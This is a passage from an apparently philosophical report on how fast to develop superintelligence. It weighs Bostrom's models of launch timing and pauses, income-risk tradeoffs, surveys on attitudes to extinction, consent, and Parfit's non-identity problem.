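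The lower death rate from the previous section matters less once people are impatient and expect better lives. If they discount the future at 3% and expect life to become twice as good, a death rate of 1% instead of 2.5% changes the best choice at 20% risk from launching immediately to waiting about a year and a half. People who are eager for a better life have a reason to dislike delay even if they are in no danger of dying during it.

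### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before advanced AI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it in their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

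In one scenario, the system is ready after five years, during which the risk falls by 5% a year. If there is then a pause, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. The first 16 months of the pause remove nearly half the remaining risk. The best pause is about nine months if the risk was 20% at the start of the scenario, about 16 months if it was 50%, and five years if it was 95%.

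Bostrom also considers what the world should do if it could choose how fast to reach that point. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 20% or 50%, it should build the system immediately instead of waiting five years, then pause for 16 months before deploying it. Superintelligence would then arrive almost four years earlier than if nobody had intervened. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80% or more, speeding up no longer helps.

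The advice is sensible if the burst of progress is real and rushing to build the system doesn't undermine it. A world that rushed might have fewer trained safety researchers when the system arrived, and several rival companies might be ready to deploy at once. The pause would then achieve less, or nobody would carry it out. The recommended lengths also depend on Bostrom's guesses about when progress slows down. Many of the best pauses in his tables last exactly until one of his phases ends, so many would probably be longer if the most productive phase lasted three years instead of 16 months.

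Someone must also be able to enforce a pause. A company that is ahead of its competitors could use its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom estimates that any such lead is only a few months. So a 16-month pause would usually require an agreement among companies or action by governments. Governments could make matters worse by exempting military projects, driving research into secret, or letting faster chips pile up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. They might also never lift the pause. For these reasons, Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

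### Testing before deciding

If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, a pause of fixed length may be too short or too long. In another model, the risk when the system first becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails the test equals its current risk. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, but repeated failures would still be informative.

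With tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the average launch comes about 14 months later than without tests, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it comes about two years earlier and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people don't have to wait as long for systems that look safe. Both scenarios leave people better off on average by the model's standard. For someone who cares about her own survival, the most attractive delay may therefore be one that ends when the evidence is good enough, rather than after a fixed time. Its value depends on whether decision-makers are willing to hold back a system that fails.

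### Priority to the worse off

Adding up everyone's years gives a gain to a healthy, wealthy person the same weight as an equal gain to someone who is poor and dying. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them would not live to see a later one. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between them and rich countries but does not close it.

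If people who are badly off get extra weight, the result depends on what makes someone badly off. Counting the years people have left gives extra weight to the old and favours speed, while counting the years they have already had gives it to the young and favours delay. Bostrom rejects the second view with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just because he is younger. Bostrom prefers to look at the total length of people's lives, and he thinks that this also favours speed in rich countries, because younger people there can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

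Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about 70 years and that living longer adds little. This would justify a much later launch, since the old would gain little and the young would have the most to lose. He thinks people find the view attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study suggests that the very old value their lives more than others suppose, but it did not measure how much people would value living for centuries.

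Another problem with the prioritarian argument for speed is that it identifies the worst off by how they would fare without superintelligence. If the launch goes wrong, the worst off will include a child who dies at six, after a shorter life than almost anyone who dies of old age during a delay. A prioritarian who cares about how people's lives actually turn out should give that child's loss a great deal of weight. So it is unclear whether priority to the worse off favours speed at all when the risk is substantial.

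### Income, survival and spending on safety

People might want advanced AI for the money rather than for longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers this case and asks when we should keep using AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. In his model, a planner decides how long to run the technology when each year of use carries the same risk. According to *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress*, on the technology blog The Digital Speaker, Jones found that people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in return for incomes 50 times as high.

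This report's own simple reconstruction shows how such a high figure can arise. Suppose that AI raises a person's income by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, and that she values a year of life at six times her annual income. Another year of AI then offers her a gain worth 10% of her income and a risk equivalent to losing 6% of it, so she accepts the risk. As she gets richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to her relative to another 10% of income. If her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her income, she stops accepting the risk when a year of life is worth ten times her annual income. This happens after 40 years, when she is 55 times as rich and has faced a total risk of 33%.

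The answer changes completely if extra money loses its value more quickly. Under a standard utility function in which doubling her income halves what each further 1% rise is worth to her, she stops after about four and a half years, when her income has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. A person who already lives comfortably has little reason to risk her life to become enormously rich.

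Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in the Jones model rises greatly once AI can also reduce mortality. For most people, extra income loses value faster than extra life does. The case for haste for the sake of living people therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth. If advanced AI would make people rich but they would still die at 85, those in rich countries should be very reluctant to take a large risk for it. People in severe poverty would have more reason to take that risk, although slower growth without advanced AI could also help them.

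Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include ordinary growth without AI and progress on safety during a pause. His original table of best pauses was wrong because the code found a local optimum rather than the best answer overall. A correction in August 2025 found that some pauses were worthwhile. As in Bostrom's models, waiting looks worthwhile only when it improves safety enough.

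Spending can also reduce the risk from AI. Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), list another paper on how much we should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that the cost-benefit analysis governments ordinarily use already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future. This analysis starts with what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then at the same rate she would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance. In a country of 340 million people, reducing the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 1,000 would therefore be worth $3.4 trillion.

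Spending of this kind could do more for people alive today than choosing the perfect launch date. In Bostrom's basic model with an initial risk of 20%, picking the best date instead of launching immediately adds less than a year to life expectancy when the risk falls by 10% a year. If a large research programme made the risk fall by 50% a year, the best wait would rise to 2.6 years and life expectancy would rise by about 150 years.

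### How much safety a delay must buy

On the impersonal argument, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises humanity's chances by one in a hundred million. For people alive today, the increase must be much larger, because some of them will die during those ten years. The table below gives this report's own estimates of how high the initial risk must be for a delay to be worthwhile for them, if the delay lowers the risk to 5%. The estimates are based on a death rate of 1% a year. Those in the last column are also based on a 3% discount rate and on life being twice as good after a successful launch.

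| Length of delay | Worthwhile if the risk starts above | If people are impatient and expect better lives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| 10 years | 13.4% | 23.7% |
| 30 years | 27.8% | 44.6% |

The figures for 30 years are probably too low, since the death rate among people alive today will rise well above 1% by then. Even so, the table shows that the advocate of speed cannot rely on a fixed threshold of 15% risk. People alive today should want to wait if two years of work would cut a 15% risk to 5%, but not if ten years would cut it only to 14%.

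This makes a strong case for the shorter delays. Amodei's "extra year or two" needs to lower the risk by two to four percentage points, and he thinks it could lower it by much more. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* needs to lower the risk by about 8 to 19 points. That is plausible if the forecasters are right about how dangerous an early launch would be, but the delay would leave living people worse off if the risk were already below 8%. A permanent ban is even harder to justify. For people who value every year equally and expect 1,400 of them, it would make sense only if the risk could never be brought below 97%. With a 3% discount rate, the figure is 44%, or 72% if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good.

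Nobody knows how quickly research will reduce the risk, and this uncertainty can matter more than any other factor. McAleese's rough guess is that the risk will fall by one percentage point a year. From a starting level of 50%, that is a relative fall of about 2% in the first year. At that pace, Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% would justify launching immediately, because waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 54%. With a death rate of 1%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 31%, which would take well over a decade.

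No single delay is best for everyone alive. Someone who had about ten years left and cared only about the length of her own life would accept a two-year delay that cut the risk from AI to 5% only if that risk had started above 22%.

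## What people alive today care about besides their own years of life

A critic can agree that only people alive today count and still think that life expectancy is a poor measure of what they have at stake. A woman with ten years left would have good reason to want advanced AI soon if she cared only about the length of her own life, but few people care only about that. She may have grandchildren she would die to protect, and she may resent a company on another continent for risking her life without asking.

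### Grandchildren and grandparents

When Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, an online forum, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that adding up years of life leaves out other things ordinary people want: for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom doubts that the wish for an understandable world favours delay, because people already don't understand most of the technology they use, and AI could explain things better or even improve people's ability to understand them.

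In his paper, Bostrom considers how concern for family might affect when people want advanced AI launched. An old woman might accept a later launch because her grandchildren have time to wait for a safer one. Young people might accept an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

A calculation with his basic model shows how this could work. Suppose the risk of launching is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and a woman with ten years left to live has a healthy 20-year-old granddaughter. A one-year delay lowers the grandmother's life expectancy by about 80 years and raises the granddaughter's by about 28. If each cared about the other as much as herself, both would want the launch now. The grandmother would prefer to wait only if she gave her granddaughter's years nearly three times the weight of her own.

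Many grandparents would say they care about their grandchildren's lives as well as their own. Most people think the old should sacrifice more for the young than the young for the old, and Bostrom's assumption that both care equally leaves this out. Love within families can therefore justify a longer delay of advanced AI, but it also gives the young a reason not to impose one lightly on their grandparents.

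### Wanting humanity to continue

Concern for elderly parents does not offset a wish for there to still be people in 2200. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he has left for future work. But living people can want humanity to continue, and an analysis that counts what living people want should count that wish too. Howarth (2011), in *Intergenerational Justice*, describes an approach to climate policy that works this way. Supporters of the approach deny that future generations have full moral standing, but they let the concern of people alive today for their children and grandchildren determine how much to spend on the future.

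Whether a person's wish for humanity to outlive her should count depends on what makes a life go well. If only her experiences matter, she loses nothing when humanity ends after her death. If getting what she wants is good for her, she can lose something without ever finding out, as a man does when his friends break a promise they made at his deathbed. Bostrom's model gives value only to the years a person lives, so it cannot represent this kind of loss.

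Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more fiercely, comparing the paper to advice for someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many other people he kills. The comparison is unfair, because the model gives the same weight to everyone alive. His better argument is that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk extinction for a small chance of immortality. The simplest version of the model implies that people with 40 years left should have gone ahead with an experiment that offered them a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. If they had gone extinct, we would never have existed and so could not complain, but it is still hard to believe that they would have chosen well.

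Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about how much people care about posterity. Habryka pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens and may even leave future generations worse off by running up debts. Another reader cited falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right, and ordinary budgets are weak evidence of how much people care about extinction because they rarely involve a choice that could cause it.

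### What surveys find

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had devised a similar comparison. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the first two outcomes differed more than the last two. Someone who thinks extinction is so terrible because humanity loses its future should say the last two differ more.

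Other participants answered a modified version of the question. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras, not humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | not asked |
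| Text mentions the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants will have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The British sample had 1,251 participants, the American sample 855 and the student sample 196. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences unless something draws their attention to those consequences. In the American sample, however, the effect of replacing death with sterilization fell just short of statistical significance.

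The survey question sets a high bar for showing concern about the long-term future, though a reader of Bostrom's paper used the survey as evidence that people don't care very strongly about it. The smaller catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and the larger one kills everyone and ends the human future. The first difference is between no catastrophe and the smaller one, and the second is between the smaller and the larger. If every death is equally bad, the second difference is greater only if losing the human future is worse than the deaths of 60% of the world's population, or about five billion people. Someone could think that losing it was as bad as four billion deaths and still choose the first difference. In a separate study of 183 Americans by the researchers who ran the survey, 78% said that human extinction would be bad.

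*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that people's answers depend heavily on what they are comparing extinction with. Of 185 Americans asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight priorities, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the medians were 15% and 40%.

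The reasons people gave for thinking extinction would be bad are more useful here than the rankings. The most popular were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first two are not about how long the respondents themselves will live.

Neither survey asked people what risk of extinction they would accept in return for centuries of life. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström predicts that most people wouldn't name 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. He says it would be paternalistic for advocates of speed to decide that these people are confused about their own interests and proceed despite a large chance of killing everyone. He seems right that a strong and widespread refusal should count for something.

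### How strong the concern must be

One reader of Bostrom's paper calculated how much longer people would delay advanced AI if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by a tenth each year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. People could then expect about 1,008 more years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The same sacrifice adds at least four years to the delay for every starting risk and rate of progress in Bostrom's main table.

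But this calculation assumes that people use the whole 10% for waiting, even if the last few years of delay add very little safety. It is more informative to ask how much they must care about humanity's survival for each further year of delay to be worth it. If a person values humanity's survival as much as V extra years of her own life, whether or not she is alive to see it, we can add V × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) to the formula for her life expectancy and recalculate the best launch date.

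If V is 140 years, a tenth of what she could gain from a successful launch, she should wait about 17 months instead of eight. A five-year wait requires a V of about 880 years, and an 11-year wait about 2,600. This is much weaker support for delay, because someone who values each of her 1,400 years equally has so much to gain that only very strong concern for posterity can justify a long wait.

Most people value distant years less than near ones. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33, so a moderate concern for posterity has more influence on the best wait. If a person values humanity's survival as much as ten years of her own life now, her best wait rises from 2.6 years to just under five. It reaches ten years if she values survival as much as 34 years of her life. These figures assume that she would mind extinction just as much if it happened a few years later.

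### Projects that need successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks the value we find in our own lives depends on humanity's survival more than we realize. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He suspects that most of us would lose interest in much of what we do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in starting work that would take generations to finish. Scheffler also considers a version in which everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no one is born to succeed them.

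Scheffler contrasts these cases with the fact that everyone now alive will eventually die, which doesn't make most people think their work is pointless. He concludes that, in some respects, the survival of strangers who haven't been born yet matters more to us than our own. Harry Frankfurt replied in the same book that many activities would keep their value because we enjoy them for their own sake. Friendship and music are plausible examples, though even a musician may care about the tradition she belongs to.

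This is another person-affecting reason to fear extinction. If a launch killed everyone tomorrow, nobody would have to live in Scheffler's doomed world, but a researcher who had spent 40 years working on a cure would lose the point of that work as well as the rest of her life. The argument has less force against a successful launch that let people live for centuries, even if few children were born, because people could carry on their own projects. Scheffler also argues that we value things partly because our time is limited. A life of 1,400 years is still limited, but if he is right, its later centuries may be worth less than Bostrom's basic model assumes, in which case people who die during a delay would lose less.

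### What we owe today's children

People differ in how much they care about posterity, and some don't care at all. Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational justice and the chain of obligation*, argues that even they have duties that extend into the distant future, because we must provide for today's children, who will in turn have to provide for their own children, and so on. If we leave today's children unable to do this, we wrong people who already exist. Howarth was answering philosophers who argue that we owe future generations little because our choices affect who will be born.

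A swindler who leaves a father unable to feed his family wrongs the father as well as the family, even though nobody blames the father. Similarly, we might wrong today's children by leaving them unable to provide for their own children. The example is a reply to the objection that people have no duty to do the impossible, so today's children will have done nothing wrong and it is unclear how we have wronged them.

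The argument works well against some forms of lasting misrule. A girl who is six when the AI is launched might grow up unable to give her children a free society, and this would count against the launch even though those children have not yet been conceived. The argument can also cover much later harms. If a flaw in the system will do no damage until 2150, today's children could give their own children a good life but could not equip them to provide for the next generation, so today's children would still be unable to do all that they should.

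However, the argument cannot explain why it matters so much whether misrule is permanent. A mother who cannot give her children freedom has much the same complaint whether the regime lasts for a century or a million years. The argument also depends on what each generation owes the next. If parents need only give their children a decent life, a regime that keeps people fed and reasonably content might be enough, even if things could have been much better.

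Extinction would wrong today's children by killing them, but people who never have children have no duties as parents. Gheaus considers why we owe children a sustainable world in *The Chain of Love and Duty*, and offers a way to close this gap in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations* (2016). She argues that today's children will have a right to become parents and to raise their children adequately. Adequate parents must leave their own children able to do the same, so each generation owes the next enough to sustain human life indefinitely. On this view, causing mass infertility would wrong living children even if it did them no physical harm.

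Today's children will also have duties to their ageing parents, and a delay could deprive them of a cure their parents need, though it would be odd to think they owe their parents centuries of extra life. But a permanent ban would prevent every later generation from offering such a cure to its own children or parents, so duties to living children support a temporary delay more clearly than a ban.

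### Consent

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a patient can refuse an operation. Kulveit objects that the analysis leaves the decision to a social planner instead of the patient. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passengers, a family of three. The driver asks their permission, and they sensibly refuse.

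In his critique of Bostrom's paper, Häggström calls for consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks would go a bit too far. He accuses Bostrom of a shockingly elitist attitude for not mentioning consent.

Bostrom told Kulveit that we can study the consequences of a decision without taking a view on who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient who will decide for herself. He also expects that the process that sets the launch date won't be ideal, so it's useful to know whether to push for an earlier or later one. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on it without permission, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient because it would lengthen her life.

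Requiring consent makes an early launch harder to justify, but it also raises a problem for delay. Suppose one of the passengers in Häggström's taxi is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. Waiting for the bridge is no longer a minor inconvenience, and that passenger can object if the others decide to wait. Similarly, a majority that votes for delay imposes a serious loss on people who will die before it ends, many of whom may have voted against it. Young children, who have the most to lose from a failed launch, can't vote.

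The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualist theory offers another way to handle such conflicts. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) applies this theory to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* She argues that people who will never exist cannot reject anything, and that the loss of civilization does not in itself give any individual a complaint. In her view, causing extinction is wrong because it harms people who exist, by killing or hurting them or by causing them distress and a loss of purpose.

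Contractualists usually compare the complaints of individuals instead of adding them up. If we measure complaints in expected years of life, a dying person could apparently reject any delay, however good it was for everyone else. In the example with a 20% risk, a year's delay would deprive a patient with a few weeks to live of almost all of the 1,120 years she could expect from an immediate launch. Nobody else would lose nearly as much from launching a year too early.

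The rest of us can defend a delay to dying people whose only hope is advanced AI. A hospital may refuse to try a procedure that has a one in five chance of destroying the building, even if it is a dying patient's only hope, because the other patients have not agreed to the risk. But it could not give that reason for withholding a treatment that endangered only her. People who impose a delay should likewise avoid banning medical AI that poses no serious threat to others, since a ban on all AI in drug research would be much harder to justify to the dying than a ban on only the systems that might kill everyone.

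### Gambling with everyone or killing some

Bostrom notes that the catastrophe probability in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore scores the same as killing 1.6 billion people at random so that everyone else can live for centuries. The reader who objected to a deal that kills 97% of humanity made a similar point about lower risks. He argued that the killing is monstrous, and that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors of the killing could have descendants. He concluded that we should not accept the gamble either.

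Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the effects on life expectancy are identical. He also pointed out that egalitarians can object to selecting victims at random, because it gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes.

The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is more helpful to a government deciding whether to ban AI than to a company deciding whether to launch it, because a company that switches on a system knowing it has a 20% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue. Leaving nobody worse off than anyone else is hardly a point in favour of extinction. Both choices impose a one in five chance of death on people who haven't agreed to it, so anyone who objects to the killing for that reason should object to the gamble too.

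### Unequal benefits and fates worse than death

The same lack of consent looks worse if some people bear the risk without sharing the benefits. Readers of Bostrom's paper worried that powerful countries might keep the new treatments for themselves, or that the treatments would take decades to spread. Someone who expects no access would not expect to live longer because of an early launch. Delay could therefore be worthwhile even without progress on safety, if governments use the time to widen access. In Bostrom's simplest model, raising the share of people who get the treatments from 50% to 60% would increase life expectancy by as much as cutting the risk from 20% to 5%.

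Another reader pointed out that an AI launch could leave people alive in servitude they couldn't escape, especially if a few powerful people made AI obey only them. Others replied that rulers with machines better than humans at everything would have no economic reason to enslave anyone, and that even selfish rulers might be generous if it cost them almost nothing. This is somewhat reassuring, but some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and their victims would have no way to resist.

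Even a small chance of a future under cruel rule matters a great deal. Suppose a year of life under cruel rule is k times as bad as a year after a successful launch is good, and people live equally long in both cases. Each percentage point of this risk then counts as much as 1 + k points of extinction risk, because people lose the good future and also suffer the bad one. If k is ten, a 2% chance of cruel rule is as serious as a 22% chance of extinction.

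Fear of tyranny justifies a longer delay only if the delay makes tyranny less likely. Bostrom warns that a government might need a powerful system of control to enforce a pause, and that this could make the world more totalitarian. Someone who worries most about tyranny should therefore examine who would enforce the delay and how they could be removed from power.

### Ways to survive a delay

People may not need superintelligence to live much longer. One reader complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough in ageing research without advanced AI. If ordinary medicine had a 10% chance of giving the average person alive today the same 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 176 years instead of 40, and the highest risk worth taking in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 87%. If the chance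 were 50%, the highest risk worth taking would be 49%.

Bostrom considers how a medical breakthrough would change the best length for a pause. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now and has a 50% chance of killing everyone. The best pause is about 16 months, but it would be more than six years if medicine had already cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and about 15 years if the discount rate were also lower. He told his critics that ageing research has made slow progress so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also considers whether weaker AI could make the world more dangerous by helping people to build biological weapons or start wars. If this doubled the death rate, the best pause at a 20% risk would fall from 16 months to less than seven months.

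Readers also suggested preserving people's brains when they die, by cooling them to very low temperatures or fixing them with chemicals, in the hope that later technology could revive them. Like an early launch, this gambles on future technology, but if it fails, it kills nobody else. Bostrom thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that current methods already preserve enough for revival. However, almost nobody uses them, and he expects social obstacles to keep it that way. People may be put off by the thought of waking up long after everyone they knew has moved on.

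If everyone who died during a delay had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model would rise from eight months to more than seven years, again at a 20% risk and 10% progress. Few people would be that optimistic about revival, and preservation doesn't help those who refuse it. But a government that imposed a delay could at least offer free preservation to anyone who wanted it.

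## How a delay changes who is born, and the non-identity problem

Most of the people who will live with the results of an early or late launch of advanced AI have not been born yet, and the launch date will help to determine who they are. This makes being careful for the sake of the people of 2100 different from fixing the stairs before a baby arrives. Parents who fix the stairs do their baby a favour, because the same baby is on its way whether or not they fix them.

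### One egg and one sperm

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) quotes a woman who finds it fascinating to wonder who we would have been if our parents had married other people. He points out that we would have been no one. Each of us grew from one egg and the one sperm, out of millions, that fertilized it, so our parents would have had different children with other partners.

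Saul Kripke defends a strong version of this idea in *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970. He asks whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman. In one sense she could, because someone could announce this discovery without contradicting himself. But Kripke argues that if she really did come from the king and queen, no child of the Trumans would have been her. They might have had a daughter who looked like Elizabeth and ended up on the throne, but she would have been another woman. Kripke accepts that Elizabeth could have become a pauper, but not that she could have come from a totally different sperm and egg.

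Kripke argues for the same claim about a wooden table. If a carpenter makes this table from one block of wood and a colleague makes another from a second block, there are clearly two tables. If the carpenter had never made this table, the colleague's table would still have been the second one, not this one. The point is easier to accept for people if we think of siblings. A child your parents conceived a year after you would be your sibling, and she would not have been you if they had never conceived you.

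Parfit needs a weaker claim than Kripke's. He says only that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed. Someone who thinks you could in principle have grown from other cells can still accept this, because the cells you grew from would not in fact have produced anyone.

He allows a whole month because a shorter gap would leave room for dispute about identity. If your parents had conceived a few seconds earlier or later, the child would have come from the same egg but almost certainly a different sperm. That child would have had some of your genes but not all, and philosophers could dispute whether the child was you. After a month, the egg would have been different too.

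### How small changes spread

A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) says that a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilizes the egg. In an example the paper takes from Greaves, anyone who drives to the shops slightly slows or speeds up many other people's journeys, and some of those people may conceive a child later that day.

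MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has altered 700,000 person-days. This looks too cautious. They assume that each person produces one child in a lifetime, and a lifetime of 73 years contains about 27,000 days, so altering 27,000 person-days should change one conception on average. They accept that many trips to the supermarket change nobody's identity, but point out that a trip might slightly alter all the later days of somebody's life.

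Once an act leads to a different child being born, the effects multiply. That child later holds up traffic, takes a job somebody else would have had, and perhaps marries someone who would otherwise have married another person. Each of these changes which other children are conceived, and those children change more in turn. Parfit compares the process to ripples in a pool.

An act's effects on who is born spread gradually. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that hundreds or thousands of years would pass after one small act before everyone it affects also owes their existence to it. Parfit considers a larger change, a policy that slightly raises the standard of living for a century. He thinks that after one or two centuries, the community would consist entirely of people who would not otherwise have been born. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had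 invented railways and motor cars.

A decision about advanced AI could quickly affect who is born. Suppose that in 2030 governments unexpectedly announce a ten-year delay. Hundreds of millions of people read the news and go to bed a few minutes later than usual. If a difference of milliseconds can change which child is conceived, many of the children they conceive that night will be different from those they would otherwise have conceived.

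On Parfit's more cautious standard, a late night is not enough to change who is born, but a delay would soon cause larger changes. An engineer who would have moved to California for an AI job stays in Bangalore and marries someone there. Had the launch gone ahead, accountants and drivers might have lost their jobs, moved house, and had children years later or not at all. Nobody can measure how long these changes would take to reach every family. Parfit's one or two centuries seems too long for a technology that could do most people's work, and a few decades is more likely. A two-month delay would have the same kind of effect, though it might take longer to spread.

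### How quickly the new people arrive

According to United Nations figures reproduced in INED's *All countries*, the world has 8.3 billion people and a birth rate of 16 per thousand. That comes to about 133 million births a year, or 364,000 a day.

Everyone alive stays fixed, as do the babies already on the way, who number about 100 million at the current birth rate. Anyone conceived after the decision may be contingent. If births continue at the same rate, about 1.2 billion people conceived after the decision will have been born within ten years, and 3.9 billion within thirty. Those are upper limits on the number of contingent people, since the decision's effects take time to spread.

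As the world's population ages, yearly deaths will rise above today's 62 million. If an average of 80 million of the people already alive or conceived at the time of the decision die each year, those conceived afterward will outnumber them in about 40 years. A successful launch that cured ageing would slow this down, because hardly anyone alive today would die. At the current birth rate, people conceived after the decision would then take more than 60 years to become the majority. People already alive could therefore have a large stake in how the world goes for a very long time, and they could also spend a very long time under bad rulers.

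### Parfit's depletion case

Parfit imagines a community that must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Compared with conservation, depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The later people have to find alternatives to the resources their ancestors used up, though their lives are still worth living.

In the version he calls Greater Depletion, the later people live about as well as we will over the next century. In Lesser Depletion, they live much better than we do now, but much less well than people would have lived with conservation. Outcome B could resemble either version. A badly run world with advanced AI might be richer than ours and still fall far short of what it could have been.

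Parfit considers a community that depletes its resources instead of conserving them. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed if the community had chosen conservation. Most people first think depletion is bad for these later people, but it is not worse for them on either of the two views Parfit considers about creating people. On one view, we cannot benefit someone by causing her to exist, but having a life worth living is still not worse for her than never existing. On the other, causing someone to exist can benefit her, so depletion benefits the later people.

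The case even seems to give us a reason to deplete. Jonsson (2021) points out in *Infinite Utility* that depletion is better for people living now and those about to be born, and worse for nobody. Someone who judges policies only by their effects on particular people would apparently have to recommend depletion.

The same puzzle can arise within one family. Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child and gives him a bad start in life. We want to tell her that waiting would be better for her child. But if she waited several years, she would have a different child, and the boy she has now is glad to be alive. The words "her child" can also mean whichever child she has, and a later section considers whether we can have obligations to people described in this way.

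### The argument about hasty AI

Suppose that an early launch in 2030 leads to lasting misrule, and that Mira is born under it in 2090. She has friends, enough to eat and work she enjoys, but she cannot vote, travel or say what she thinks. Her life is much worse than most people's lives would have been if the world had waited until 2040. The non-identity argument says that those who hurried did not wrong her:

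1. A decision wrongs someone born later only if it is worse for her than the alternative would have been.
2. If the world had waited, Mira would never have existed.
3. Mira's life is worth living.
4. Having a life worth living is not worse for her than never existing.
5. So the early launch did not wrong Mira.

The same goes for everyone else whose existence depends on the early launch and whose life is worth living.

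The first premise works well in ordinary cases. Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child would have walked through unharmed if he had buried the glass, so he has harmed her, and it is no excuse that she had not been born when he left it. Still, many philosophers reject the account of harm behind this premise. It seems to MacAskill and Mogensen that the account appeals mostly to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. The next section considers alternatives.

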